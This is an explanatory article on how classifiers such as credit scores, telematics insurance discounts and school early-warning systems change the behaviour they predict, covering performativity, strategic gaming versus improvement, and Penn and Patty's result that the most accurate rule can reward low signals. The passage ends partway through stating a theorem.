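# How classifiers change the outcomes they are designed to predict

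## What does it mean for a classifier to change the outcome it predicts?

A classifier is a rule that uses information about a person to assign one of a few labels. Banks use classifiers to set loan terms, and tax agencies use them to decide whom to audit. The designer usually builds the rule from records of past cases and judges it by how well its labels match what the people in those cases went on to do. But the label itself often affects behaviour, which this test does not account for. If a bank labels a borrower risky, it charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A taxpayer who expects an audit may report more income. Sociologists and economists have studied such effects for about a century, but machine learning researchers took them up only recently.

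### A lending rule and its errors

Suppose a bank has lent to 100 people, all at the same interest rate. Eighty repaid and 20 defaulted. The bank now wants to charge risky customers more, and it has a credit score between 0 and 100 for each person. The score is a signal, meaning noisy evidence about how someone behaves. The designer picks a cutoff of 50. People who score 50 or more get the standard rate, and people who score below 50 get a higher one. Testing the rule on the 100 past borrowers gives this table, known as a confusion matrix.

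| | Standard rate (favourable label) | Higher rate (unfavourable label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 72 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Defaulted | 6 (false positives) | 14 (true negatives) | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

"Positive" here means the favourable label, and repaying is the compliance that the label exists to recognise. The base rate, the share of people who comply, is 80%. The true positive rate is the chance of the favourable label for someone who complied, 72 out of 80 or 90%. The false positive rate is the same chance for someone who did not, 6 out of 20 or 30%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that match the person's behaviour, is 86%. (Work on disease or crime often counts the harm as the "positive", which swaps the names of the cells.)

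A model's predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match observed rates, so that 30% of the people assigned a 30% risk of default do default. Of the 22 borrowers below the cutoff, 14 defaulted (64%), as did 6 of the 78 above it (about 8%). A model that predicts a 64% risk for borrowers below the cutoff and 8% for those above it is therefore calibrated on these borrowers.

Now suppose the bank applies the rule to 100 new customers exactly like the old ones. Twenty-two of them pay the higher rate, and the extra cost pushes into default three of the eight among them who would have repaid. Defaults rise from 20 to 23. The rule's labels now match behaviour in 72 + 17 = 89 cases, so accuracy rises. The true positive rate rises to 94% (72 of 77) and the false positive rate falls to 26% (6 of 23). All three measures are better than on the old records, but only because the bank's own terms pushed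 three people into default. Only calibration gets worse, since 77% of the low scorers default where the model predicted 64%. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) also uses credit default to show that a bank's model may not be calibrated to the outcomes that follow from acting on it.

This effect is called performativity, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, define as a causal influence of predictions on their own target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act rather than describing one.

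### Gaming the test and learning the subject

People can respond to a classifier by changing the evidence about themselves or by changing the outcome it is used to predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. A family that finds this out can raise the prediction by buying books, but the student learns nothing from them if nobody reads them. Studying would also raise the prediction, but it would do so by making the child a better student.

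*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses causal terms to distinguish two ways people change their features, the recorded inputs to the classifier, in response to its rule. A change is gaming if it alters the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement if it causes a better outcome. Telling them apart requires knowing a counterfactual, which is what the person's outcome would have been if they had changed those features, given the features they started with. Most designers can't determine this directly from their data, which record each person in only one condition.

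Classical theory in this area assumed that people game the classifier. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes the older models as ones in which a person's features change but their true label does not, and it drops that assumption. In its model, a person's chance of truly qualifying changes with their features, so gaming and improvement occur together, and the decision rule in use helps determine which changes count as gaming.

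The rule also affects which response improves a person's result most. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) gives the example of a class with a test and homework. One unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to the score on each. A unit spent on a shortcut for one of them adds 3 to that score alone. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the teacher counts only the test, the test shortcut adds 3 to a student's mark and studying adds 2. If the teacher adds the two scores together, studying adds 4 and either shortcut adds 3. Only the weight given to homework differs between the two cases.

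When a prediction changes the true outcome, researchers call the effect outcome performativity. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) write the probability of an outcome as p\*(x, ŷ), where x is a person's features and ŷ is the prediction. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of graduating if the school does nothing and a 75% chance if the school flags the student as at risk and sends help. Then p\* has two values for the same student, so we can't give the student's probability of graduating without specifying the school's prediction.

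Kim and Perdomo hold the features fixed, so their formalism covers what happens after the flag but not what the student does beforehand to avoid it. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, applies the idea to any case where behaviour depends on the algorithm, including behaviour before the label. This broader sense is more useful for loans, fines and audits, where people often know that a judgement is coming.

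### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

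Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes a self-fulfilling belief from one that is merely correct by asking whether the outcome would change if only the belief changed. If a teacher thinks a student is gifted, teaches that student better, and the student excels, the belief was self-fulfilling only if the same student would have done worse under a teacher who expected little. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the sequence and think the belief simply reflects the facts. The bank above meets this condition because its records show low scorers defaulting but don't identify the three who would have paid at the standard rate.

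Some predictions are meant to be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. American school districts likewise use early warning systems to estimate each student's chance of graduating, then direct resources to those at high risk of dropping out. Kim and Perdomo observe that accuracy becomes paradoxical here. If a district flags 100 students who would all have dropped out, and its help keeps 40 of them in school, a later check against the records will show 40 errors, even though every flagged student would have dropped out without help. Kim and Perdomo call this a tension between *forecasting* outcomes and *steering* them.

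Self-fulfilling and self-defeating labels also affect different people. When a person's outcome would be certain without the label, a self-fulfilling label can change it only if the classifier was wrong about that person, as with the three borrowers who would have repaid. A self-defeating label changes the outcome of someone the classifier was right about, like the 40 students. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) notes that some formal models allow an effect only where the classifier errs. These models can describe the bank's self-fulfilling labels but not the school's self-defeating ones.

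### Can a published prediction still come true?

Economists ran into this problem when forecasting the whole economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the argument, any forecast that carried authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction did not seem to help, because people would react to the adjusted version too. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train, where each tries to allow for what the other expects and the reasoning has no natural stopping point.

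Two decades later, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about predictions that make themselves true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to take out their money, and the withdrawals break the bank. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a *false* belief and leads people to act in ways that make it true. It then perpetuates "a reign of error" because the believer can point to the outcome as proof.

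Merton's essay was mainly about race in the United States, and one of its cases closely resembles a classifier. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as strikebreakers. Exclusion shut those workers out of most jobs except the ones that strikes left open, and the strikebreaking that followed seemed to justify the label. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black members. Biggs is less sure about a companion case, in which whites withheld money from Black schools because they believed the pupils inferior. If hostility would have led whites to withhold the money anyway, the belief was a rationalisation and caused nothing. Merton discussed the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

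Herbert Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani gave Morgenstern a formal answer in 1954. Simon studied the effect of published polls on elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They all asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and still be right. Let p be the published prediction and R(p) the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the prediction, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, its graph must therefore meet the line R(p) = p. A prediction published at that value of p comes true even after the public reacts to it.

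For a worked case, suppose that a credit bureau publishes a predicted default rate for some group of borrowers, and that lenders charge the group more when the prediction is higher. Let the resulting default rate be

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

A prediction of 0.2 is too low because it produces a default rate of 0.3, and a prediction of 0.6 is too high because it produces a rate of 0.5. The prediction equals the rate it produces when p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If the bureau announces that 40% will default, 40% do. Without a prediction there would be no extra charge and the rate would be 0.2, so this accurate forecast caused half of the defaults.

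A record of correct forecasts does not even show the direction of the effect. Suppose instead that the prediction prompts help for the borrowers, so that R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The correct prediction is again 0.4, but the default rate without it would have been 0.6, so the forecast has prevented a third of the defaults. An observer who sees only that the prediction and the outcome were both 0.4 cannot tell this case from the previous one.

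The 1954 result shows that a correct prediction exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. In the lending example, if lenders give the prediction half as much weight, the 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the correct figure drops from 0.4 to about 0.27. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

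A correct forecast may not exist if the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half. Infections stay low with distancing and run high without it. Any forecast above one half is therefore followed by few infections and any other forecast by many, so no published forecast is correct.

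Classifiers are especially likely to have no correct prediction to make, because a label has no intermediate values. Suppose a student will graduate if the school flags them as at risk of dropping out, and will drop out otherwise. Whichever label the school assigns will be wrong. The paper proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each response. For example, a forecaster could predict many cases of a disease without distancing and few with it, and both predictions would hold whatever the forecaster published.

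### What machine learning assumes instead

Supervised learning, the standard method of fitting a model to examples whose outcomes are known, does not account for a classifier's effect on outcomes. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed population, and that the people the model will be used on come from the same population. The designer fits the model on some of the examples (the training data) and measures its errors on others (the test data). In the lending case, both sets would consist of past borrowers who all paid the same rate, so even a very large test set would include nobody who had experienced the effects of being labeled.

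Perdomo and colleagues relax the standard theory's assumption that the distribution of people and outcomes, D, is fixed. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The standard theory is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Otherwise, a designer who chooses a model also partly chooses the population on which it will operate. In practice, engineers see this change as distribution shift and usually respond by retraining the model on newer data.

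A classifier can influence outcomes in two ways, and both occur in lending. One is that people anticipate the label and change their behavior. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty describe a student who studies because a high score on a college-readiness test leads to a good college, and people who commit less fraud because an algorithm may catch them. Similarly, a borrower might change payment habits before applying for a loan. This affects only people who expect to be classified and have some idea of how.

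The other route is the treatment that follows the label, such as a higher interest rate or extra help at school. This route doesn't require the person to anticipate anything, since a borrower who has never heard of credit scoring still pays the higher rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might account for the effect of its own charges by predicting default separately at each interest rate, much as in the Covid example. They think customers who adapt in advance are a harder problem, because their adapting undoes the correlations that the model learned from past borrowers.

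## How does the prospect of being classified change what people do?

People who know they will be classified can act beforehand. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) model each person as weighing the burden of complying against how much it improves their chance of the favourable label.

Suppose a car insurer offers $100 off to drivers whom its tracking device rates as safe. The device gives that rating to 90% of careful drivers and 30% of careless ones. Driving carefully therefore raises a driver's chance of the discount by 60 percentage points, which is worth $60 on average. A driver who would need $40 to put up with driving carefully will do it for the discount, but one who would need $80 won't.

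### The decision to comply

In the general model, events happen in this order:

1. Each person learns their own cost of complying, c. The designer knows how costs vary across the population but not what any one person's cost is.
2. The designer publicly commits to a rule.
3. Each person, knowing the rule, decides whether to comply.
4. Each person's behaviour produces a noisy signal. Compliance tends to produce higher signals.
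5. The rule turns the signal into a label, and the person receives the reward or penalty that goes with it.

Let r₁ be the value to a person of the favourable label and r₀ the value of the unfavourable one. The stakes are the difference, r = r₁ − r₀. Someone who complies gets the favourable label with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), so complying is worth

r₁ × TPR + r₀ × (1 − TPR) − c.

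Someone who doesn't comply gets the favourable label with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR) and pays no cost, which is worth

r₁ × FPR + r₀ × (1 − FPR).

Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that complying is at least as good when

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The term in brackets is the incentive gap. For the insurer it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and multiplying it by the $100 stakes gives the $60 above. Only the difference in premium between the two labels affects behaviour here, so a $100 discount for good drivers has the same effect as a $100 surcharge for bad ones.

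To get from one person to a population, let F(x) be the share of people whose cost is x or less. The share who comply is then

F(r × gap).

Some people would rather drive carefully anyway, so their cost of complying is negative. They make up F(0), the share who comply when the label gives them no reason to. Compliance stays at F(0) if the stakes are zero, because then nobody cares which label they get. It also stays there if the rule doesn't depend on the signal, as when the insurer gives everyone the discount or assigns it by lottery. The true and false positive rates are then equal, so driving carefully doesn't change a person's chance of getting the discount. Penn and Patty (2023), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, call such a rule a null classifier.

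A rule can also give some people almost no incentive to change what they do, while still giving one to others. In *Algorithmic Classification*, Penn and Patty give the example of a woman who thinks an employer is very unlikely to hire a woman, even a qualified one. She has less reason to get the qualification than a man who expects the employer to take his seriously.

### How much a cutoff can change

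Penn works through a case with stakes of 5. The cost of complying follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 for people who comply and 0 for people who don't. With no incentive, 23% of people comply.

If the designer gives the favourable label to everyone with a signal of 0.5 or more, about 69% of compliers and 31% of non-compliers receive it, so the incentive gap is 0.38. Multiplied by stakes of 5, this makes complying worth about 1.9. About 88% of people have costs below that, so they comply. The rule changes the behaviour only of people with costs between 0 and 1.9, who are 65% of the population.

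Other cutoffs do less:

| Cutoff | True positive rate | False positive rate | Incentive gap | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the favourable label) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 23% |
| −1 | 98% | 84% | 0.14 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 | 88% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 0.14 | 47% |

A cutoff of 2 is much stricter than a cutoff of −1, but it produces the same compliance. Most people get the favourable label under the lenient rule and miss it under the strict one, whether or not they comply. The best cutoff is 0.5, where the gap between compliers' and non-compliers' chances of getting the label is widest. Raising a cutoff slightly takes the label away from people whose signals were just above it. This widens the gap if non-compliers are more likely than compliers to produce signals in that range, and narrows it if they are less likely. The gap is therefore widest where the two are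 equally likely, which here is halfway between 0 and 1.

Compliance also depends on the stakes. With the cutoff at 0.5, compliance would be 36% at stakes of 1, 51% at 2, 88% at 5 and over 99% at 10.

The designer's public commitment matters because the designer may later want to abandon the rule. Suppose 88% of people have complied under the 0.5 cutoff, and the designer now cares only about labelling them correctly. Most people with signals a little below 0.5 complied but were unlucky, so the designer would make fewer mistakes by lowering the cutoff to about −1.5. But if people had expected the lower cutoff, they would have thought complying would raise their chances of clearing it by only 6 percentage points, and only about 33% would have complied.

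### Changing the evidence instead

Much of the computer science on this subject assumes that people can change the features a classifier sees but not which label is correct for them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who can alter their features before the Jury sees them, at some loss of utility. The Contestant values acceptance at 1 and rejection at −1, and so will turn a rejection into an acceptance if the alteration lowers their utility by less than 2. The Jury tries to give the label that fits the Contestant's *original* features, but the alterations can fool it.

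Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and that parents will buy up to 50 more to get a child in. If the school sets the cutoff at 100, children from every home that started with 50 or more can get in. If it sets the cutoff at 150, only homes that started with 100 or more can reach it, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But families who started with between 100 and 150 books must then buy books that nobody will read to get a place the school already meant to give them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), which uses books at home as its motivating example, finds that the rule that is best for the institution also places a high burden on the people it classifies.

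Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated roughly how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the message. A classifier that allowed for spammers changing their messages to avoid detection did better than a standard one, even with only a little of this gaming and with considerable errors in the estimated costs.

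A stricter cutoff has different effects in the two models. In the school example, it changes how many books people buy but not which children deserve admission. In Penn's example, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 2 cuts the share of people who comply from 88% to 47%, which changes the population the designer is trying to label.

Kleinberg and Raghavan are closer to Penn and Patty on this point, as are Miller, Milli and Hardt, who drew the causal distinction between gaming and improvement. Both groups are interested in responses that really change behaviour, and in how a rule can encourage the right ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier example of a class with a test and homework showed that a rule has to make real effort a better choice than both doing nothing and taking any available shortcut.

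A rule that achieves this for everyone might still label some people wrongly. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives a procedure for determining whether there is a linear classifier that labels everyone correctly and leads everyone who can improve to become qualified. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff.

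### Adding the option to cheat

Penn and Patty model shortcuts by adding a third choice, which they call cheating. Cheating improves a person's signal without making them compliant, and it costs some fraction of what complying would. The designer counts a cheater as a non-complier.

In one example, the stakes are 3 and cheating costs 40% as much as complying. The cost of complying averages zero across the population, so half would comply with no incentive. Signals centre on 2 for compliers, 1.75 for cheaters and 0 for everyone else, so cheaters look much like compliers. The most accurate single cutoff, 1.11, gives the favourable label to 81% of compliers, 74% of cheaters and 13% of people who do neither.

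Someone whose cost of complying is 1 would net about 1.4 from complying, 1.8 from cheating, and 0.4 from doing neither. This person cheats, but would comply if cheating were impossible. Across the population, 65% comply, 35% cheat, and almost nobody does neither. Without the option to cheat, 98% would comply at the same cutoff.

Making cheating a little more expensive wouldn't solve the problem. Complying raises the chance of the favourable label by 68 percentage points and cheating raises it by 61, compared with doing neither. Because cheating provides about 89% of the benefit, it remains worthwhile for some people unless it costs at least 89% as much as complying.

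The designer can also raise compliance to 69% by moving the cutoff to about 1.9, halfway between the typical cheater and the typical complier. The gain is small because the two groups' signals overlap so much. Penn and Patty note that a designer who wants compliance may choose a stricter cutoff when cheating is possible, while one who wants accuracy may do better with two cutoffs.

### Drivers with a device in the car

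These models leave open how strongly real people respond, and whether they improve or only look better. Car insurance is a good place to check because insurers record accidents as well as driving scores. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. Customers got a discount averaging 4.6% for joining. At renewal, the insurer adjusted their price again based on their score, typically with a discount of around 7%, but a bad enough score could raise the price. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

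Drivers chose whether to be monitored, and careful drivers may be more likely to sign up, so comparing them with other customers would not show how much monitoring itself changed their driving. Jin and Vasserman therefore compared the same drivers' insurance claims during monitoring and afterwards, and subtracted the change over the same period among unmonitored customers. Monitored drivers had 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than after it came out. Since the average driver was monitored for only 142 days, they estimate that six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30%. They found no sign that the two groups' claims moved differently in later periods, when nobody was monitored.

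Volunteers were also safer drivers to begin with. The change in behaviour accounts for only 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers in the first period, so simply comparing the groups would have overstated the effect of monitoring.

This is good evidence of outcome performativity. If drivers had raised their scores without driving more safely, their claims would not have fallen. The study counted liability claims from accidents involving at least one other party, which are harder to leave unreported than a scrape in a car park. Claims rose again when monitoring ended, as the model predicts. Without the device, careful driving could no longer improve a driver's score, so the incentive gap fell to zero.

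The insurer wanted to know how risky drivers would be later, but it was measuring them while they were driving more carefully than usual. Even so, drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the first period after monitoring.

The device beeped at risky driving and drivers could look up their trips online, but both stopped when the financial incentive did. Jin and Vasserman say they therefore can't separate people's response to being watched from their response to the discount. They also think the effect is probably larger among volunteers than it would be for the average driver, since people who can't easily change how they drive have less reason to sign up.

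### Borrowers who see their scores

Credit scores affect far more people than driving scores do, and *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on them. American lenders commonly use FICO scores to judge applicants. In June 2015 the student lender Sallie Mae began showing borrowers their FICO scores on its website. It sent quarterly emails to about 90% of a group of more than 400,000 borrowers, reminding them that they could see their scores, and sent none to the rest, who could also log in and look.

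After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who got no emails had a payment at least 30 days late on their recent record. The share was 0.7 percentage points, or 4%, lower among those who got emails. Their credit scores were also about two-thirds of a point higher, on an average of 676. These effects are small, but fewer than half of the email group opened any of the emails in the first year, and only 21.4% viewed their score. For borrowers who looked because of the emails, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that late payments fell by 9 percentage points, or about half, and that scores rose by 8 points. This estimate assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to look at their scores. By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments had faded and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on scores mostly lasted.

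The experiment left the scoring formula and the stakes unchanged, so borrowers must have been responding to what they learned. In a survey, those who got the emails were 3.4 percentage points less likely to overestimate their own score, which suggests that some learned their credit was worse than they had thought. Someone who wrongly believes their credit is good may see little need to protect it. Some of the emails also explained how a score affects the cost of borrowing or the chance of renting a flat, but these worked no better than the plain ones.

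Borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638 responded most, with late payments falling by 3.2 percentage points. Many American mortgages require a score of 620, and people near a cutoff have the most to gain from a few extra points, but the pattern could arise without anyone thinking about a cutoff. Borrowers with higher scores rarely paid late, so most of them had little to improve. Those with the lowest scores tended to have accounts that were already at least 90 days overdue, which are harder to put right.

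Lenders want borrowers to pay on time, so this looks more like improvement than gaming. But the data include only what lenders report to credit bureaus, which leaves out savings. Some borrowers may have run down their savings to pay their cards on time.

### What if people don't know the rule?

One objection to the incentive model is that it assumes people know the rule, and they usually don't. FICO's formula is proprietary, and the car insurer didn't tell drivers how their driving would determine their discount. Hardly anyone could state the true and false positive rates of a classifier that is used to classify them.

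People can respond to a rule without knowing it exactly, though. They act on the incentive gap they believe exists, so a wrong belief changes the size of the response. In Penn's example with a cutoff of 0.5, 58% would comply if everyone thought the gap was half its real size, compared with 88% if they knew its real size and 23% if there were no incentive.

The insurer told the drivers that it was tracking high mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking, and during the first two months it told them what discount they were on track to receive. This was evidently enough information for them to act on, given how much their claims fell. The borrowers also seem to have known which behaviours counted. For all but one of the behaviours listed in a survey, over 90% of respondents who had received no emails could correctly say whether it was good or bad for their credit. But only about half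 could place their own score within a range of 100 to 150 points. Even these figures may overstate what borrowers knew, because only 3,511 people answered the survey and they had better credit than those who didn't.

So the objection seems wrong if it means that people can't respond to a rule they don't fully understand, but right that the model's exact numbers depend on knowledge people lack. The two studies don't test those numbers, since neither varied the stakes or the cutoff to see how compliance changed. They also provide little evidence about people who don't know they are being scored.

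Designers sometimes keep a rule secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues point out that this is unreliable, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. The incentive model also suggests that people who can't tell what the classifier rewards have no reason to do more of it. The insurer compromised by disclosing the behaviours that counted but not the formula.

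Both rules rewarded what people would expect, which probably helped. A driver can guess that harsh braking counts against them without seeing the formula. If a rule penalised the behaviour it was supposed to recognise, people would have to learn this from the designer or from experience before it could discourage them.

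## Why can the most accurate classifier discourage the behaviour it rewards?

Penn proved that a designer who cares only about labelling people correctly can sometimes do best with a negative threshold rule, which gives the favourable label to people whose signals fall below a cutoff. A car insurer using such a rule would give its discount to the drivers whose devices recorded the most harsh braking, which would look like a bug. Complying tends to raise a person's signal, so under this rule it lowers their chance of the favourable label. The incentive gap is negative, and fewer people comply than if the label gave them no incentive at all.

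### People who behave alike are easier to classify

When the signal is noisy, the number of people the designer mislabels depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people who comply. If we assume for now that the rule doesn't affect behaviour, the most accurate cutoff in Penn's example from the previous section labels 69% of people correctly when half the population complies, 81% when 80% comply and 90% when 90% comply. Accuracy is also 81% when 20% comply and 90% when 10% comply. Near either extreme the signal adds little, because giving everyone the majority's label is already right most of the time.

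When people respond to the rule, the designer still can't make the signal less noisy, but can choose a rule that moves compliance away from 50%. Penn and Patty describe this as making the target "easier to hit". Accuracy improves whether compliance moves towards 100% or towards zero, so if few people would comply anyway, discouraging them may be easier than getting everyone else to comply.

This can't happen in models such as the game between a Jury and a Contestant, where each person's correct label is fixed.

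### How a negative threshold wins

Without any incentive, 23% of people in Penn's example comply. Rewarding people whose signals are above 0.5 raises this to 88% but labels only 69% of people correctly, since 31% of compliers fall below the cutoff. Among rules that reward signals above a cutoff, the most accurate uses a more lenient cutoff of about −0.1, which gets 81% of people to comply and labels 78.7% correctly.

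The most accurate negative threshold gives the favourable label to people with signals below about −1.4. Only 13% of people comply, and about 80% of labels are correct. Penn reports 80.1%, using rounded shares. Unrounded shares give 79.8%, which is still higher than the accuracy of the positive threshold. The table shows outcomes for 1,000 people under each threshold and under a rule that refuses everyone.

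| | Refuse everyone | Positive threshold (−0.1) | Negative threshold (−1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, favourable label | 0 | 699 | 1 |
| Complied, unfavourable label | 227 | 110 | 132 |
| Did not comply, favourable label | 0 | 103 | 70 |
| Did not comply, unfavourable label | 773 | 88 | 797 |
| Correct labels | 773 | 787 | 798 |

Refusing everyone produces 227 errors, all of them people who complied. The negative threshold gives the favourable label to 70 people who did not comply, which adds 70 errors. But the prospect of getting the label without complying leads 94 people to stop complying, and the rule wrongly refuses 95 fewer compliers, so it makes 25 fewer errors overall than refusing everyone.

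The people who change their behaviour would have complied without the classifier. Under the negative threshold, complying lowers a person's chance of the favourable label by about 7 percentage points, which at stakes of 5 is a loss of 0.36. This loss deters people whose cost of complying is between −0.36 and 0, who slightly prefer to comply for its own sake.

Overall accuracy does not show how poorly the rule works for people who comply. Only 1 of the 133 people who complied gets the favourable label, and the other 70 people who get it did not comply.

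The designer is most confident that people did not comply when their signals are very low. People who don't comply are about ten times as likely as compliers to have a signal below −1.4 (8.1% against 0.8%). Rewarding signals this low therefore discourages compliance more, for each wrong label it creates, than rewarding any other signals. In a set of slides on the model, Penn and Patty call a negative threshold the "cheapest" way to induce non-compliance.

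The lead can be larger than one percentage point. In an example from *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty set the stakes at 4 and let costs vary less from person to person, so that 16% comply without an incentive. Under the best positive threshold, which is 85% accurate, 91% comply, while under the best negative threshold, which is 87% accurate, 7% comply.

### Why the best rule has a single cutoff

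By Penn's theorem, a more complicated rule, such as one that rewards several separate bands of signals, is never more accurate than the best threshold, positive or negative. The theorem assumes that higher signals point more strongly to compliance.

The argument starts from the definition of accuracy. If p is the share of people who comply, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

Write g for the incentive gap, TPR − FPR. Replacing TPR with FPR + g gives

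accuracy = p × g + (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × FPR.

With the stakes fixed, compliance p depends only on the incentive gap g. Among rules with the same g, the first two terms are therefore constant and only the false positive rate varies. The designer wants the highest false positive rate available if more than half of people comply, because 2p − 1 is then positive, and the lowest if fewer than half comply.

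In Penn's example, positive thresholds of −0.1 and 1.1 both produce an incentive gap of 0.32, so 81% of people comply under either. But the false positive rate is 54% at the lower threshold and 14% at the higher one. Multiplying that 40-point difference by 2p − 1, which is 0.62 when 81% comply, gives a 25-point difference in accuracy. The lower threshold is 79% accurate and the higher one 54%.

For any given false positive rate, threshold rules give the highest and lowest true positive rates available. Rewarding the highest signals reaches the most compliers, because compliers are most common there relative to non-compliers, and rewarding the lowest signals reaches the fewest. On a graph of true positive rates against false positive rates, the positive thresholds therefore form the upper edge of the attainable region and the negative thresholds form the lower edge. A designer who keeps g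 fixed must change both rates by the same amount, and can keep doing so until the pair reaches the upper edge if g is positive or the lower edge if g is negative.

Penn and Patty extend the theorem to designers with goals other than accuracy, and to designers who can give the favourable label to only a limited share of people, like a university with a fixed number of places. They divide the signals into narrow bins and check whether the designer would gain by rewarding people in each bin. The gain is a weighted sum of compliers' and non-compliers' chances of landing in the bin, with the same weights for every bin. The ratio of those two chances rises steadily from the lowest bin to the highest, so the gain changes sign at most once and the designer needs only one cutoff.

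### When the most accurate rule includes a lottery

If the signal takes only a few values, the designer can't adjust a cutoff finely and may do better by randomising. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, Penn and Patty consider a signal that is either good or bad and is right 75% of the time. The stakes are 10 and costs average zero, so half of people would comply without an incentive.

Suppose the designer gives the favourable label to everyone with a good signal and nobody else. Complying raises a person's chance of the label from 25% to 75%, and with stakes this high almost everyone complies. A quarter of those who comply still get a bad signal by chance, so only 75% of labels are correct. The designer can be nearly certain that anyone with a bad signal complied, and would make far fewer errors by giving everyone the favourable label. But if people expected that, only half would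 comply, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

The most accurate rule gives the favourable label to everyone with a good signal and to a randomly chosen 63% of people with a bad one. Complying still raises a person's chance of getting the label by 18.5 percentage points. That is enough to make 97% of people comply, and about 89% of labels are correct.

If the average cost of complying is 1 instead of zero, only 16% of people comply without an incentive, and the most accurate rule discourages compliance. It gives the favourable label to 8% of people with a bad signal and to nobody with a good one. Compliance falls to 8%, and about 87% of labels are correct. The best rule that favours good signals labels only about 84% of people correctly.

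Penn and Patty point out that a classifier's designer may deliberately randomise some labels to influence behaviour. An auditor who found people with identical records getting different labels might mistake this for a fault.

### Objectives that rule out negative thresholds

Whether a negative threshold can be optimal depends on the designer's objective, which Penn and Patty describe by the value the designer places on each cell of the confusion matrix. A designer who maximises accuracy values each correct label at 1 and each error at 0. The table compares this objective with one based on precision, the share of favourable labels that go to people who complied.

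| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A₁: complied, favourable label | 1 | 1 |
| A₀: complied, unfavourable label | 0 | w |
| B₀: did not comply, favourable label | 0 | 0 |
| B₁: did not comply, unfavourable label | 1 | w |

An employer with the precision objective values hiring a qualified person at 1, hiring an unqualified person at 0, and hiring nobody at some w between 0 and 1. The employer will want to hire anyone whose chance of being qualified is above w.

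Penn and Patty's Theorem 2 says that a negative threshold is never optimal if the objective meets these conditions:

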